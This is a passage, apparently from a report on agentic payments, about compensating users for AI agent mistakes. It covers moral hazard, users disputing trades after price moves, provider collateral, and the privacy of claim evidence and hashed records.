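Compensation can make users less careful. Someone with full cover has little reason to read a transaction summary or set a sensible spending limit. An insurer could reduce this problem by making users bear part of the loss. With a 10% share, a user would pay 900 USDC of a 9,000 USDC loss.

Users may also reinterpret an ambiguous request after the price moves. If ETH falls by 20%, a user whose agent bought 500 USDC worth has lost 100 USDC and may insist that they never wanted the trade. If ETH rises, they can keep the profit and say nothing. Goodwin warns merchants that customers who regret a purchase may similarly claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

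Refusing all compensation gives the provider less reason to improve the agent. Making providers deposit collateral gives them a financial stake in avoiding mistakes. In the ARS simulation, collateral requirements also prevented some failures by stopping risky jobs from going ahead, although this result depends on assumptions about how providers and users would respond.

The evidence needed for a claim can expose more than the disputed payment. A user's conversation with the agent may reveal details about their health, family or savings, and linking it to a wallet address can also reveal the wallet's past transactions. Luitel warns that even a random task reference can let companies connect a person's activities, and recommends making it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved.

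VAI keeps the full records off the blockchain and publishes only their hashes. But the verifier still sees the records when a user files a claim, and a hash may not hide a short, predictable instruction, because someone could hash likely phrases such as "sell 1,000 USDC" until one matched. Adding a long secret random value before hashing would prevent this. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent instead shows the merchant only the checkout details and the payment network only the payment details. That protects the user's privacy during the purchase, but whoever settles a dispute over the agent's interpretation would still need to read the original request.
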